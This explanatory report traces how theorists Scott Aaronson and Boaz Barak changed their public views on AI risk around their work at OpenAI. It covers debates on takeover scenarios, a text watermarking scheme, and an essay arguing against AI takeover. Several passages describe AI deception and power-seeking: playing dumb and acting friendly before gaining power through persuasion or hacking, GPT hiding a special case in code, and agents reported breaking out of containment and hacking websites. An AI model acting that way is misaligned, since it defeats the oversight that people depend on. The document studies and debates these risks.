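# How senior theorists' public views on AI risk changed after they worked at frontier AI labs

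## Who the theorists are and what counts as a change of view

Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about which problems a computer can solve and how much time, memory or data solving them requires. Since 2022, several well-known members of the field have taken paid positions at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Two of them, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin and Boaz Barak of Harvard, have written at length about whether AI endangers humanity. Both wrote on the subject before joining OpenAI and continued while working there.

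These theorists' public statements are evidence about whether working at a lab changes what a respected outsider says about the danger of AI, and if so, why. Their views might change because they see experiments and unreleased models that other people do not. Their salary, colleagues and, usually, a confidentiality agreement might also influence what they say. Or perhaps nobody changes much, and labs mostly attract people who already share the views common there. Outsiders can check only stated views, meaning what a person published or said on the record, and not private beliefs.

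### Why a lab would want a complexity theorist

Both men made their names outside AI. Aaronson told The Texas Orator (2024) that he had spent 20 years on the theory of quantum computation. Barak worked on cryptography and on computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are. One of his papers, published in *Nature* in 2014, describes how an inspector could confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning how it works.

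When OpenAI approached Aaronson in the spring of 2022, he wondered why it wanted a quantum computing theorist. In April 2023, he told Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, and that plenty of people knew far more about it.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. It gets harder once the system does things its overseers could not do themselves, because they then have to check the work of something more capable than they are. Complexity theorists have studied an idealized version of that problem for decades. Their most famous open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. One of their surprising theorems, written IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak checker who may ask random follow-up questions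 can verify a huge range of claims made by a party with unlimited computing power that might be lying.

Safety researchers wanted to know whether theorems like this could help people verify the behaviour of a powerful AI. In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 blog post that announced his new job, Aaronson reported that they were keener on the idea than he was. His own answer was "maybe, on some level!" He started with a few possible projects. One was to develop a theory of learning for settings where a single wrong query could kill the learner. Another was to study what it means to explain why a neural network produced a particular output, and how hard such an explanation is to find. A third was to study how weaker agents can verify stronger ones. In machine learning it is typically easier to recognise a good output than to produce one, but the gap is modest compared with the exponential gap that theorists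 conjecture for the hardest problems in NP. Engineers can also use a better generator to build a better recogniser. Aaronson wanted a mathematical model in which someone could prove how far that method can go.

Paul Christiano, whom Aaronson had taught as an undergraduate at MIT, moved from quantum computing to AI safety before Aaronson did and helped start OpenAI's safety group. Aaronson says Christiano was largely responsible for bringing the intuitions of complexity theory into the field, for example in the proposal that two AIs should debate each other in front of a human judge.

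A less flattering reason for a company to hire a famous professor is to benefit from his reputation. Aaronson raised this concern himself within days of the announcement, writing that he could not prove it wrong and that people would have to judge him by his work.

### Where each man worked, and when

Aaronson planned to spend one year at OpenAI, starting the week after his June 2022 post. He would work mostly from home in Texas and keep 30 percent of his time for his students and his quantum centre in Austin. The leave lasted two years, which his home page gives as the academic years 2022–23 and 2023–24, and his CV lists him as a visiting researcher on OpenAI's alignment team from 2022 to 2024. Aaronson (2024) wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the leave was due to end that summer. He published the post in May, just after the two people who had recruited him, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike,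 resigned from the company. *In Support of SB 1047*, his September 4, 2024 post backing a Californian AI safety bill, says that he had finished at OpenAI and was an ordinary professor again. In the fall of 2026 he is teaching a course on alignment theory at Austin.

Barak's start date is a little less clear. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff since January 2024, but Aaronson's *Updates!*, posted about November 18, 2023, already calls him "now OpenAI colleague". Perhaps Barak had agreed to come and had not yet started. For anything he wrote in the last weeks of 2023, it is safest to treat him as already attached to the company. He had looser ties well before that. His CV lists a paper with Sutskever that appeared in 2020 and a talk at an OpenAI workshop on alignment in February 2023.

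Barak has not left OpenAI. According to his home page, he has split his time between OpenAI and a Harvard professorship since the fall of 2025. In September 2026, his profile on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, still listed him on OpenAI's alignment team. At Harvard he teaches *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), whose fall 2026 schedule runs to December 3 and includes a question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

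| Date of a text | Aaronson's position | Barak's position |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-June 2022 | Professor at UT Austin | Professor at Harvard |
| Mid-June 2022 to late 2023 | OpenAI, on leave from UT Austin | Professor at Harvard |
| January 2024 to summer 2024 | OpenAI, on leave from UT Austin | OpenAI, while keeping his Harvard chair |
| September 2024 to fall 2025 | Professor at UT Austin | OpenAI, while keeping his Harvard chair |
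| Fall 2025 to December 2026 | Professor at UT Austin | Part time at OpenAI, part time at Harvard |

Aaronson's public views can be compared before, during and after his lab work, but Barak's can be compared only before and during, because he is still at OpenAI. It is too early to tell whether any change in Barak's views there would reverse after he left. Aaronson's departure was not a complete break either, because in May 2024 he said he was open to future sabbaticals or consulting work with AI organisations.

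### The dangers in dispute

People who argue about AI risk often worry about different things. *Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Aaronson gave Filan fairly ordinary examples: students who hand in machine-written homework, and states and companies that produce propaganda, spam and hoaxes far more cheaply than before. More serious cases include using AI for help with weapons or with breaking into computer networks.

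*Loss of control* is a scenario in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. Its extreme form is "takeover". *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay Barak wrote with his regular co-author Ben Edelman in November 2022, describes a version in which AI systems pursue long-term goals that conflict with humanity's and grow powerful enough to destroy much or all of it. Some people close to the labs think loss of control could happen soon. In September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

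*Concentration of power* means that AI lets a small group, such as a government or a company, rule unchecked. It overlaps with misuse. Barak and Edelman include surveillance by repressive regimes among the harms that humans do with AI, which they separate from loss of control. But a group could also gain such power legally, by owning the systems everyone else depends on, and few people would call that misuse. Power could also pass to AI itself. In a LessWrong comment, Barak rejected both AI dictators, "benevolent or not", and replacing democracy with an unelected council, however wise.

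People disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how to rank these dangers. When Aaronson began reading about AI safety, he found two communities, one that mostly feared biased algorithms and another that mostly feared superhuman machines. Each accused the other of missing the point. He thought they were at two ends of one continuum.

### Two dated texts

Showing that a theorist changed their mind requires two dated texts by that person on the same question, and a record of where they worked at each date. This strict rule excludes much interesting material, including what people say about their own past.

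Some people argue that it would be better if today's models were less safe, so that an early accident would serve as a warning. Barak replied on LessWrong that one should distrust any plan to make things worse now so that they can be better later. He called himself "obviously biased" as a member of OpenAI's alignment team, but added that he had held this position for a very long time. That may well be true, but it is a recollection made from inside the company, and only an older text could confirm it. Both older and newer texts by Barak are available. LessWrong's dated list of his posts shows six between late September 2025 and the end of January 2026.

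Recollections of change need the same care, because they may not show when the change happened. In May 2024, near the end of his leave at OpenAI, Aaronson wrote that he had avoided the subject of AI catastrophe for 15 years and that this "now seems like a huge mistake". He had already described the shift in June 2022, before his first day there, so two years in the job can't have caused it. He cited his 2008 post, *The Singularity Is Far*, as an example of his earlier scepticism. He credited his new optimism about alignment research partly to the theoretical groundwork of Christiano and others, and even more to GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's text and image generators, which anyone could see at work. OpenAI's products may therefore have influenced him before he worked there.

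Even in this example, the line between before and during employment is unclear. By the time Aaronson wrote that post, he had accepted the offer, talked intensively with OpenAI staff, spent a week among safety researchers in the San Francisco area and, it seems, signed a non-disclosure agreement. Texts from the weeks around a hiring belong to neither period and deserve less weight than texts from years earlier.

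Silence is even weaker evidence of what a theorist thinks. Aaronson (2022) told his student audience in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that OpenAI was happy for him to talk about safety, but that he was not allowed to discuss some topics, such as the abilities of its newest systems. If he published nothing while working there about how fast unreleased models were improving, readers can't infer from that what he thought.

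### Five questions inside one

The rule requires two texts on the same question, and "Is AI dangerous?" is too vague to count as one. A view on AI risk contains answers to at least five questions:

1. How soon will very capable AI arrive?
2. How likely is it that AI systems take over?
3. Which danger ranks first: misuse, loss of control, concentration of power or something else?
4. Which remedies work? Candidates include better training, monitoring, computer security and law.
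5. Should AI development slow down?

The answers can change separately. Imagine a theorist called Ruth, who in 2022 expects AI that can do most scientific work by about 2050 and puts the chance of AI takeover at 5 percent. By 2026 she has watched the models improve and expects such AI by 2030. Her estimate for takeover is still 5 percent, because she always thought the danger depended on whether AI systems would conspire with one another against the people who run them, and she has seen no sign that they do. She may now want development to slow down, though, because laws and institutions have four years to adapt instead of the 28 she once expected. A journalist who reported that Ruth was "more worried about AI" would be right that her timeline had shortened, but would wrongly imply that she thought takeover was more likely.

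Real theorists also combine the answers in ways that are hard to classify. In 2022, Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people in many creative and technical fields within a few decades but doubted the takeover scenario. Some answers are also too vague to compare closely. Aaronson complained to Filan that people who asked him about dates "just want a number", and he declined to give one. He said that if he were good at that sort of forecast, he would be a very rich investor and not a professor. Because his 2023 statements describe timing and likelihood only in words, comparing them with later ones could reveal only a large change of view.

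### A trap in the dates

The two best-known texts considered here came out in the same week of November 2022. Aaronson's blog post *Reform AI Alignment* set out a moderate position on AI risk and contrasted it with an "orthodox" one centred on takeover. The other text is a sceptical essay by Barak and Edelman. Both read like the opening statements of independent academics, so a careless reader might wrongly assume that both predate the writers' work at AI labs and look for changes afterwards.

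Only Barak's essay counts as a "before" view, since he wrote it with Edelman about a year before he joined OpenAI. Aaronson wrote his post "nearly halfway into my year at OpenAI". In an update dated November 22, Aaronson called the timing of the two pieces a coincidence and noted "a striking amount of convergence" between them, but said that neither side endorsed everything the other wrote. Barak and Edelman placed their essay in Aaronson's "Reform" camp in a note at the top.

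Aaronson and Barak were old friends in a small field, so their agreement hardly counts as two independent readings of the evidence. It does show that someone could hold this position in 2022 without working at a lab. Barak's November 2022 essay can serve as his baseline, but Aaronson's must come from June 2022 or earlier, preferably from well before OpenAI contacted him.

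## Scott Aaronson before, during and after OpenAI

In 2008, Aaronson thought human-level AI was too remote to spend his life worrying about. In September 2026, two years after leaving OpenAI, he wrote that the Singularity, the point at which AI starts to transform human life beyond recognition, had already begun. His dated posts and comments show roughly when parts of his view changed, though other parts may not have changed.

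### Before OpenAI

The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted that by about 2045 advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology would let people upload their brains to computers and live forever. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, agreed that no known law of physics forbids this, but he did not expect it by 2045, "or even 2300". If forced to guess, he wrote, he would put human-level AI many more centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises.

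His main reason came from complexity theory, where researchers are used to problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve. They set such a problem aside and look for an easier one that somebody would have to solve first. Aaronson treated human-level AI this way, as he did P versus NP. He also suspected that such a distant goal would prove to be the wrong one by the time anyone got close, and he thought the few clever people already working on it were enough. His own brief work in AI, which included programming a robot soccer team at Cornell, had given him the impression that the field was lively but nowhere near matching a billion years of evolution. His remaining reason was the Doomsday Argument, according to which we would be surprisingly early humans if vast numbers of people were still to come, though he took it only as a check on optimism.

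In 2008, Aaronson was gloomy about civilisation because he feared that people, rather than machines, would bring war, ruin the climate and exhaust resources. If witty machines asked for rights and then made humans obsolete, he wrote, he would "salute our new overlords". He also doubted that such machines would be beyond our understanding, because above a fairly low threshold any computer can simulate any other, only faster or slower. He therefore pictured a superhuman AI as something like a very fast human whose actions we could follow in slow motion.

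Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He noted that powered flight looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a century away, and still looked that way when it was five years away. I think this is the better argument, and Aaronson had already made part of it himself when he wrote that even the greatest mathematicians could not tell how far they were from the summit. Someone who can't judge the distance has no basis for putting it at millennia. In an undated letter on his website, Aaronson gave a different reason for doubt, that AI probably has no single "key" for anyone to find.

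By June 2022, before he started at OpenAI, Aaronson's views had already changed considerably. That year he also argued with the psychologist Steven Pinker over whether superintelligence was a sensible idea. Looking back in November, he called his position "the curse of the moderate". He had to tell Pinker's admirers that AI might well surpass people in virtually every domain this century, with enormous effects, while telling Yudkowsky's that this would not automatically make the world go "FOOM", the field's word for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities.

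### Eight contrasts and a reply

In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson borrowed the labels "Orthodox" and "Reform" from Judaism, joking that if AI alignment was a religion, as people often charged, it was now big enough to have a Reform branch. Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, represented the Orthodox branch, and Aaronson listed eight differences between the two branches.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who largely shared the Orthodox view, wrote the most thorough reply in the comments. He found the first four contrasts lopsided but "basically right" and called the last four unfair mischaracterisations. He said he was not speaking for his employer, which he did not name. He joined OpenAI in 2022, so he may well have been Aaronson's colleague at the time.

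They disagreed most about what a catastrophe would look like. In Aaronson's account, the Orthodox worry almost entirely about an AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them in pursuit of some strange goal. Reform thinkers accept that this could happen but worry at least as much about people using powerful AI as a weapon, a danger they expect much sooner. Kokotajlo accepted this description but disputed the timing. He guessed that AI would enable people to destroy the world only about a year before it could do so alone, while Aaronson thought the gap would last decades. Kokotajlo put the chance that someone would destroy the world in that year at about 5 percent, far below his estimate of the chance that AI itself would.

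If that gap lasts decades, people can deal with misuse now and learn from weaker systems before the worst ones arrive. If it lasts a year, dealing with misuse first leaves almost no time for anything else.

Aaronson also disagreed with the Orthodox about speed. He wrote that they feared an AI that goes from looking harmless to plotting everyone's death within hours or days. He expected a "slow-moving trainwreck" like climate change, in which informed people see the trouble decades ahead but can't line up everyone's incentives to prevent it. Kokotajlo, who expected a few months to a few years, objected that even Yudkowsky often mentioned periods as long as six months. Aaronson then proposed to count a year or less as FOOM and a decade or more as its opposite, and placed himself firmly in the slow camp. When another reader asked whether complexity theory lay behind this view, he said no, and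 that he found it hard to believe anyone could forecast the whole future of civilisation from one technology.

Aaronson said that pure intelligence has its limits, "just like in high school". To take over, a hostile superintelligence would still need a power supply, reliable ways to act on the physical world and probably human allies. Kokotajlo replied that nobody denied this. He said a clever AI would get those things by playing dumb, acting friendly and then using persuasion or hacking, so the disagreement was probably about how hard it would be to recruit people. Aaronson answered that he had spent 15 years reading stories in which an AI emails instructions to a laboratory, the laboratory unwittingly builds self-reproducing nanobots, and the world ends. He expected enormous bottlenecks in the last step.

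Other readers pointed out that charisma is also a product of the brain. Aaronson asked why, in that case, Fields Medalists don't rule the world. If "intelligence" includes whatever makes people rich and powerful, he said, the word just means the ability to become rich and powerful. Vanessa Kosoy, a commenter, replied that the field does use the word in roughly that way, to mean the ability to reach one's goals.

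Kosoy also objected, without relying on the definition, that even if progress is slow, people will hand more and more work to AI because it does the work better and more cheaply. Eventually, on this argument, AI systems will run all the machinery that keeps people alive. This objection is harder for Aaronson to answer because people would lose control even if he is right about the slow timetable and the need for power supplies.

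The Orthodox camp, as Aaronson described it, also thought a few elite engineers would decide the outcome over the next decade or two, whereas he thought everything was connected. For example, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might change which country gets the best chips. Kokotajlo told him to "crunch the numbers", arguing that pandemics and nuclear war were terrible risks but small compared with misaligned AI, and that a good future required roughly a thousand engineers to do a good job on safety. Aaronson replied that this assumed the conclusion. He thought that for at least the next century, an AI with the goal of killing everyone would have to do it mainly through familiar routes, such as pandemics and nuclear weapons.

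Aaronson considered it close to a moral duty to win broad public support for any AI policy. Kokotajlo thought it mattered more to convince experts, since people accept vaccines without understanding them. He also thought the public would be furious if it knew what the AI industry was doing, but would find out too late. Aaronson conceded that safety experts should act alone if that were the only way to save the world, but before believing that it was, he would remind himself "about 500 times" that his own judgement might be corrupt. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major funder of AI safety, had just collapsed.

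Aaronson and Kokotajlo came closest to agreeing about the "pivotal act", a drastic step to stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AI, such as using an aligned AI to run worldwide surveillance. Aaronson worried that such an act would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo said the Orthodox shared this worry but thought that, without a pivotal act, someone would eventually build a misaligned AI. He gave a milder example, in which a narrow AI helps copy alignment researchers' minds into computers so that they can think faster. He also thought the term had done more harm than good. Aaronson still objected that nobody knew enough about what a useful pivotal act would involve for the idea to help.

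Aaronson wanted safety researchers to study existing systems and win over mainstream scientists. Kokotajlo said that he would love mainstream science to join in but that it moved too slowly. He also asked what an image generator's failures could teach anyone about an AI that deceives its makers. Aaronson gave three examples of what researchers had learned from existing systems. A small amount of extra training had suppressed a surprising amount of bad behaviour in language models. Researchers could train a model to lie and then find something like its true beliefs inside it. And automating art and intellectual work had proved much easier than automating robots, the reverse of what an earlier generation expected. These are real lessons, but none came from a model that was trying to hide its goals from the people studying it, which was the case Kokotajlo had asked about.

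Some readers disliked the labels themselves. One commenter on the blog wrote that the contrasts divided people within the real groups instead of separating one group from another, since plenty of people who don't expect doom are still wary of public campaigns. LessWrong readers complained that such names create camps and encourage people to defend a side. These critics had a point, since another commenter scored himself Reform on five contrasts, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Aaronson said he had never argued that the Reform side was right and had only suggested his leanings, "writing checks that will need to be cashed later".

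### Two probabilities that don't compare

Aaronson put numbers on the danger twice in his first year at OpenAI, but the lower second figure is not enough to conclude that he became much less worried in the four months between them. In a comment on the November 2022 post, he agreed with the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity had at least a 1 in 6 chance of going extinct within a century, from any cause. He added that AI would more likely than not have played a role, because he expected it to play a role in everything. Together, these estimates imply at least a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 percent, of extinction with AI somehow involved. His figure in the March 2023 post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* was 2 percent.

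The smaller number is for a narrower event. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson reported that his critics understood it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys all humans. The 8 percent would also cover a war or an engineered pandemic in which people used AI, and he had said in the same comment that such misuse was far more likely than a machine uprising. The two figures are therefore compatible and don't show that he changed his mind.

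The 2 percent was also partly a joke. He said he took the geometric mean of about 50 percent, which his rationalist friends might consider sane, and about 0.1 percent, which all his other friends might, so that both camps would sneer at him equally. (The result is about 2.2 percent.) He was more interested in making people less confident that they knew what should count as "AI doom". *Five Worlds of AI*, a post he wrote with Barak in April 2023, addresses that problem by sorting possible futures into five kinds. One is a dystopia in which AI mostly strengthens oppressive people and institutions, which the post separates from the future in which AI wipes out humanity.

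### Data or a theory

Aaronson had known Yudkowsky's circle since about 2006 but had kept his distance. He explained why to Filan in April 2023, saying that science needs more than an important problem. Researchers also need either experimental data or a clear mathematical theory, so that something outside themselves can show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had an exact theory through decades without large experiments, and deep learning had endless data despite having almost no theory. For a long time, he said, AI alignment had neither, and its arguments about what an all-powerful mind would do reminded him of theology.

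Aaronson had stayed away from alignment work, but after GPT he thought it was a good time to start, because people could misuse it straight away and researchers could see which defences worked. He told Filan that he and Yudkowsky had "literally switched positions", since Yudkowsky had spent decades urging everyone to work on alignment and now thought humanity was doomed. Filan pointed out that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try.

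The work he chose at OpenAI fits the rule. He looked for a way to mark text written by GPT so that students, spammers and propagandists could not easily pass it off as human. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token $i$ a probability $p_i$ and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, a function with a secret key gives each possible token a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. This number depends on that token and the few before it, and looks random to anyone without the key. The program then picks the token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$.

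To a reader without the key, each token still appears with probability exactly $p_i$, so the quality of the text does not suffer. This is because the rule is equivalent to picking the token with the smallest value of $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. If $r_i$ is uniformly random, that value behaves like a random waiting time with rate $p_i$, and the chance that a given wait ends first is proportional to its rate. Someone who has the key can recompute the $r_i$ from the text alone, without the prompt, and add up $\ln(1/(1-r_i))$ for the tokens that appear. Marked text has a higher total on average. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to tell whether text is marked grows like $(1/\delta^2)\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\delta$ is the average unpredictability of each token and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of error. If the text is half as unpredictable, the detector needs four times as much of it,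 and very predictable text, such as a list of prime numbers, can hardly be marked at all.

OpenAI had built a prototype by the time of the interview but had not put it into its products. Aaronson admitted that any such safeguard works only if the maker of the AI uses it. He hoped that high training costs would keep the best models limited to perhaps three companies for a few years, so that only those three would have to be persuaded to use safeguards. After that, he expected people to run slightly older models at home without them. He preferred a world with some deepfakes and offensive images to an authoritarian crackdown on what people do with their own computers, but he would support much stronger restrictions once AI was clearly getting people hurt or killed.

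Aaronson was optimistic because he expected AI to get better at lying gradually, as it had with mathematics, so that people would catch many clumsy attempts before they faced a skilled one. As an example, he described GPT's attempt to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The model gave the suspicious condition a name that meant "not five". He thought it was about as good at deceit as a preschooler. He said that if AI jumped straight from harmless to secretly plotting, Yudkowsky was right and people might as well give up. He found the gradual path more plausible and also more useful to work on, though its usefulness is not evidence that it will happen.

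### What he said would change his mind

When Filan asked what would make him more or less worried, Aaronson said he would relax somewhat if AI became more powerful but people kept using it as a set of tools, with no more sign of a plot than from Excel or a search bar. He already expected companies to build systems that carry out errands on their own, because they would be so useful, and this worried him "somewhat".

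Aaronson said he would be more scared when an AI first deceived people for a purpose of its own, copied itself across the internet or covered its tracks. He also wanted a test on which people could recognise superhuman answers and a high enough score would mean the AI was clever enough to plot against them. Chess did not qualify, since computers had been superhuman at it for a quarter of a century without endangering anyone. Open mathematical problems might come closer, because experts can recognise a solution that they could not find. He named the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP and the mathematician Paul Erdős's prize problems, and mentioned tests of hacking and deception as alternatives. If the trend on such a test pointed into a range that people had already agreed was dangerous, they would have a case for halting AI development that they could explain to any government or business, and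 he could "clearly imagine" that moving him into the doomers' camp.

Aaronson never said which score would be high enough. His statement is still unusually useful because he made it while employed at OpenAI and named public events that anyone could check later.

### After OpenAI

Aaronson's support for SB 1047 in September 2024 shows that he wanted some regulation of AI, but not how likely he thought an AI takeover was. In February 2026, he announced that he was hosting a talk in Austin by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky (Aaronson, 2026). He gave no opinion of the book in the announcement, and hosting the talk does not imply that he agreed with Soares.

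The plainest change came on September 15, 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, he and other sceptics used to say a superintelligence would not emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. People would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and they would see AI solve famous mathematical problems. That would be the time to panic. He wrote that both had now happened. An OpenAI model had just completed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, with important contributions from human mathematicians. He described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, honestly updated, and wrote it out as three lines of capital A's.

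Aaronson's memory of 2006 is hard to check because the 2008 post doesn't list any such warning signs. The 2023 interview lists several, including both escaping AI and famous theorems. From at least that point on, he was applying a standard he had set in advance.

Aaronson also conceded that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about "the greatest challenge facing civilization in our lifetimes". In April 2023 he had told Filan that AI was one ingredient in a "stew of worries" with climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and authoritarianism. By September 2026 he expected the rest of our lives to revolve mostly around AI and how well people direct it. He had reversed his view of how AI ranks among the world's problems, but he had not fully adopted the Orthodox view. Yudkowsky also holds that AI takeover is the likely result, while Aaronson wrote that there was still enormous uncertainty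 about what the future would look like.

On October 7, Aaronson (2026) used his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, to describe 372 mathematical results that OpenAI had released the day before. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the first famous conjecture he had named to Filan, followed on November 20. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained it from Anthropic's models. He added that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and "the end of the entire known world", within 12 to 18 months, but he did not adopt their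 forecast.

Yudkowsky drew a firmer conclusion from the same proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces remarks in which he called it the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. He argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including improving AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Aaronson's 2023 criterion needs an argument of this kind, because a theorem alone doesn't show that a machine can plot or would want to.

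On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that he prayed "this terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world his children would be glad to live in. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. He said the past week looked very much like how he had always imagined an AI singularity would start, and he hoped it would be a singularity only for hard mathematical problems. He joked that he had wondered whether his wife's sneezing fit was caused by a swarm of nanobots, a scenario he had made fun of in 2022.

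In these three November posts, Aaronson mostly asked people to stop denying what was happening. He did not call for a slowdown, although he had said in 2023 that progress on this kind of problem could justify one.

Aaronson made his boldest statements more than two years after his leave ended, and he based them on what he called "the front-page news". But he also had sources of his own. On November 25 he wrote that "multiple reliable sources" had made him virtually certain that the labs had unpublished discoveries about breaking cryptography, though he was much less sure what those discoveries were.

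In the table below, a dash means that none of the texts discussed here gives a clear answer. He may have had one.

| Question | Before OpenAI (2008) | At OpenAI (November 2022 to April 2023) | After OpenAI (September 2024 to November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will very capable AI arrive? | Probably centuries or millennia | Effects at least as large as the Internet's are certain; he gives no date for superhuman AI | The Singularity has already begun, unevenly |
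| How likely is an AI takeover? | – | About 2 percent, half in jest | – |
| Which AI danger ranks first? | – | Misuse, probably decades before AI could destroy the world alone | – |
| Which remedies work? | – | Research on existing systems, watermarks, public involvement, and tougher limits once people get hurt | Law, at least in the form of SB 1047 |
| Should development slow down? | – | Yes, if a measurable trend points to danger | – |

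## Boaz Barak's case against AI takeover before he joined OpenAI

The fullest record of Barak's views on AI takeover before he joined OpenAI is an essay he wrote with Ben Edelman in November 2022. The organisers of an essay competition at the Future Fund, a charity financed by FTX's founder, suggested the idea. In a note to LessWrong readers, Barak and Edelman described the essay as something between an ordinary collaboration and an adversarial one, and said that its views were closer to Barak's than to Edelman's. It is therefore a fair guide to Barak's position. In the comments, each man replied for himself, and Edelman made the biggest concessions.

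Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people "over the next few decades" at software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least parts of scientific discovery. They also expected people to use it for war and manipulation, and pointed out that Stalin and Kim Jong-un had both controlled nuclear weapons. They doubted only that the AI systems themselves would end up in charge.

### What a takeover would require

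Barak and Edelman thought people had better reasons to worry about chess programs than about calculators, which beat everyone at arithmetic but frighten nobody. The best chess programs gain nothing from a human partner, and even their makers don't fully understand how they choose their moves. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess and Go program, also learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and gets a reward for good results. It may sacrifice its queen to win much later. People fear an AI that could plan this way in the real world, with humanity as its opponent.

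Barak and Edelman sorted AI systems by how far ahead they plan. A short-term AI produces work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, software or a mix of shares to hold for a week. It can also act in the world, for instance by driving a car. A long-term AI pursues a strategy over years, for example to maximise a company's value over the next decade, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until it has played out. They said an AI has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to reach that goal.

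Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people will lose control to AI only if two things are true. First, someone must build a powerful AI with long-term goals. Second, AIs with long-term goals must be the only powerful AIs in several key domains, so that a country or company that used only AIs with short-term goals would be at a severe disadvantage.

Barak and Edelman accepted, for the sake of argument, that powerful long-term AI will exist, but disputed the idea that no other AI will be powerful. They argued that a rogue AI would face people better equipped than those of 2022, with excellent short-term AIs to write code, find security holes and watch for trouble. If those people and their AIs together are about as capable as the rogue AI, it can't simply overpower them. Barak and Edelman imagined a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely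 by AI, and said it wasn't obvious that the second would win.

### Would an AI make a better chief executive?

Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would take over mainly because they thought extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Weather forecasters with powerful computers can easily beat a rule of thumb for tomorrow's weather. For a day several months away, they can do little better than the seasonal average, and a larger computer would hardly help. Barak and Edelman thought business and politics were similar, because both involve many people who are hard to predict.

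Barak and Edelman compared two ways a company might use AI in its leadership. An AI adviser would simulate the effects of a decision and explain its recommendation in terms of something people can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a person would decide. An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy, and the only justification for it might be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The company would have to follow it blindly for years to benefit. Barak and Edelman thought that real life was too chaotic for such plans to work well and that sensible boards wouldn't trust them. They could not rule out an AI with superhuman intuition, but they saw no evidence for one in what deep learning had achieved by then.

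They also used data from Dal Bó and colleagues, who had compiled Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, along with the men's later occupations and earnings.

| Occupation | Average test score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
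| Mayor | 0.6 | 679 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argued that leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent in cognitive ability if their jobs mainly required processing information quickly. But the heads of Sweden's largest firms scored lower than the country's doctors, while earning three times as much. Barak and Edelman doubted that companies paying this much were all making a mistake by not choosing cleverer chief executives.

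The table is good evidence that Swedish firms and voters don't choose leaders mainly by test scores, but poor evidence that intelligence doesn't help a leader. Suppose boards choose the top 0.1 percent of men by talent for running a company, and this talent has a correlation of only 0.25 with test scores. If both follow a bell curve, the chosen men will score on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is the figure for the heads of large firms. So intelligence can make someone a better chief executive even if few chief executives are geniuses. Average scores also rise with the size of the firm, which counts against Barak and Edelman's argument. And the table covers only humans, so it can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

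Christiano, Aaronson's former student, made several of these objections in the comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. He wrote that "you basically can't get any juice out of this data". Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay. He added that even if cleverer executives do better, a human executive might get the same benefit from the advice of short-term AIs.

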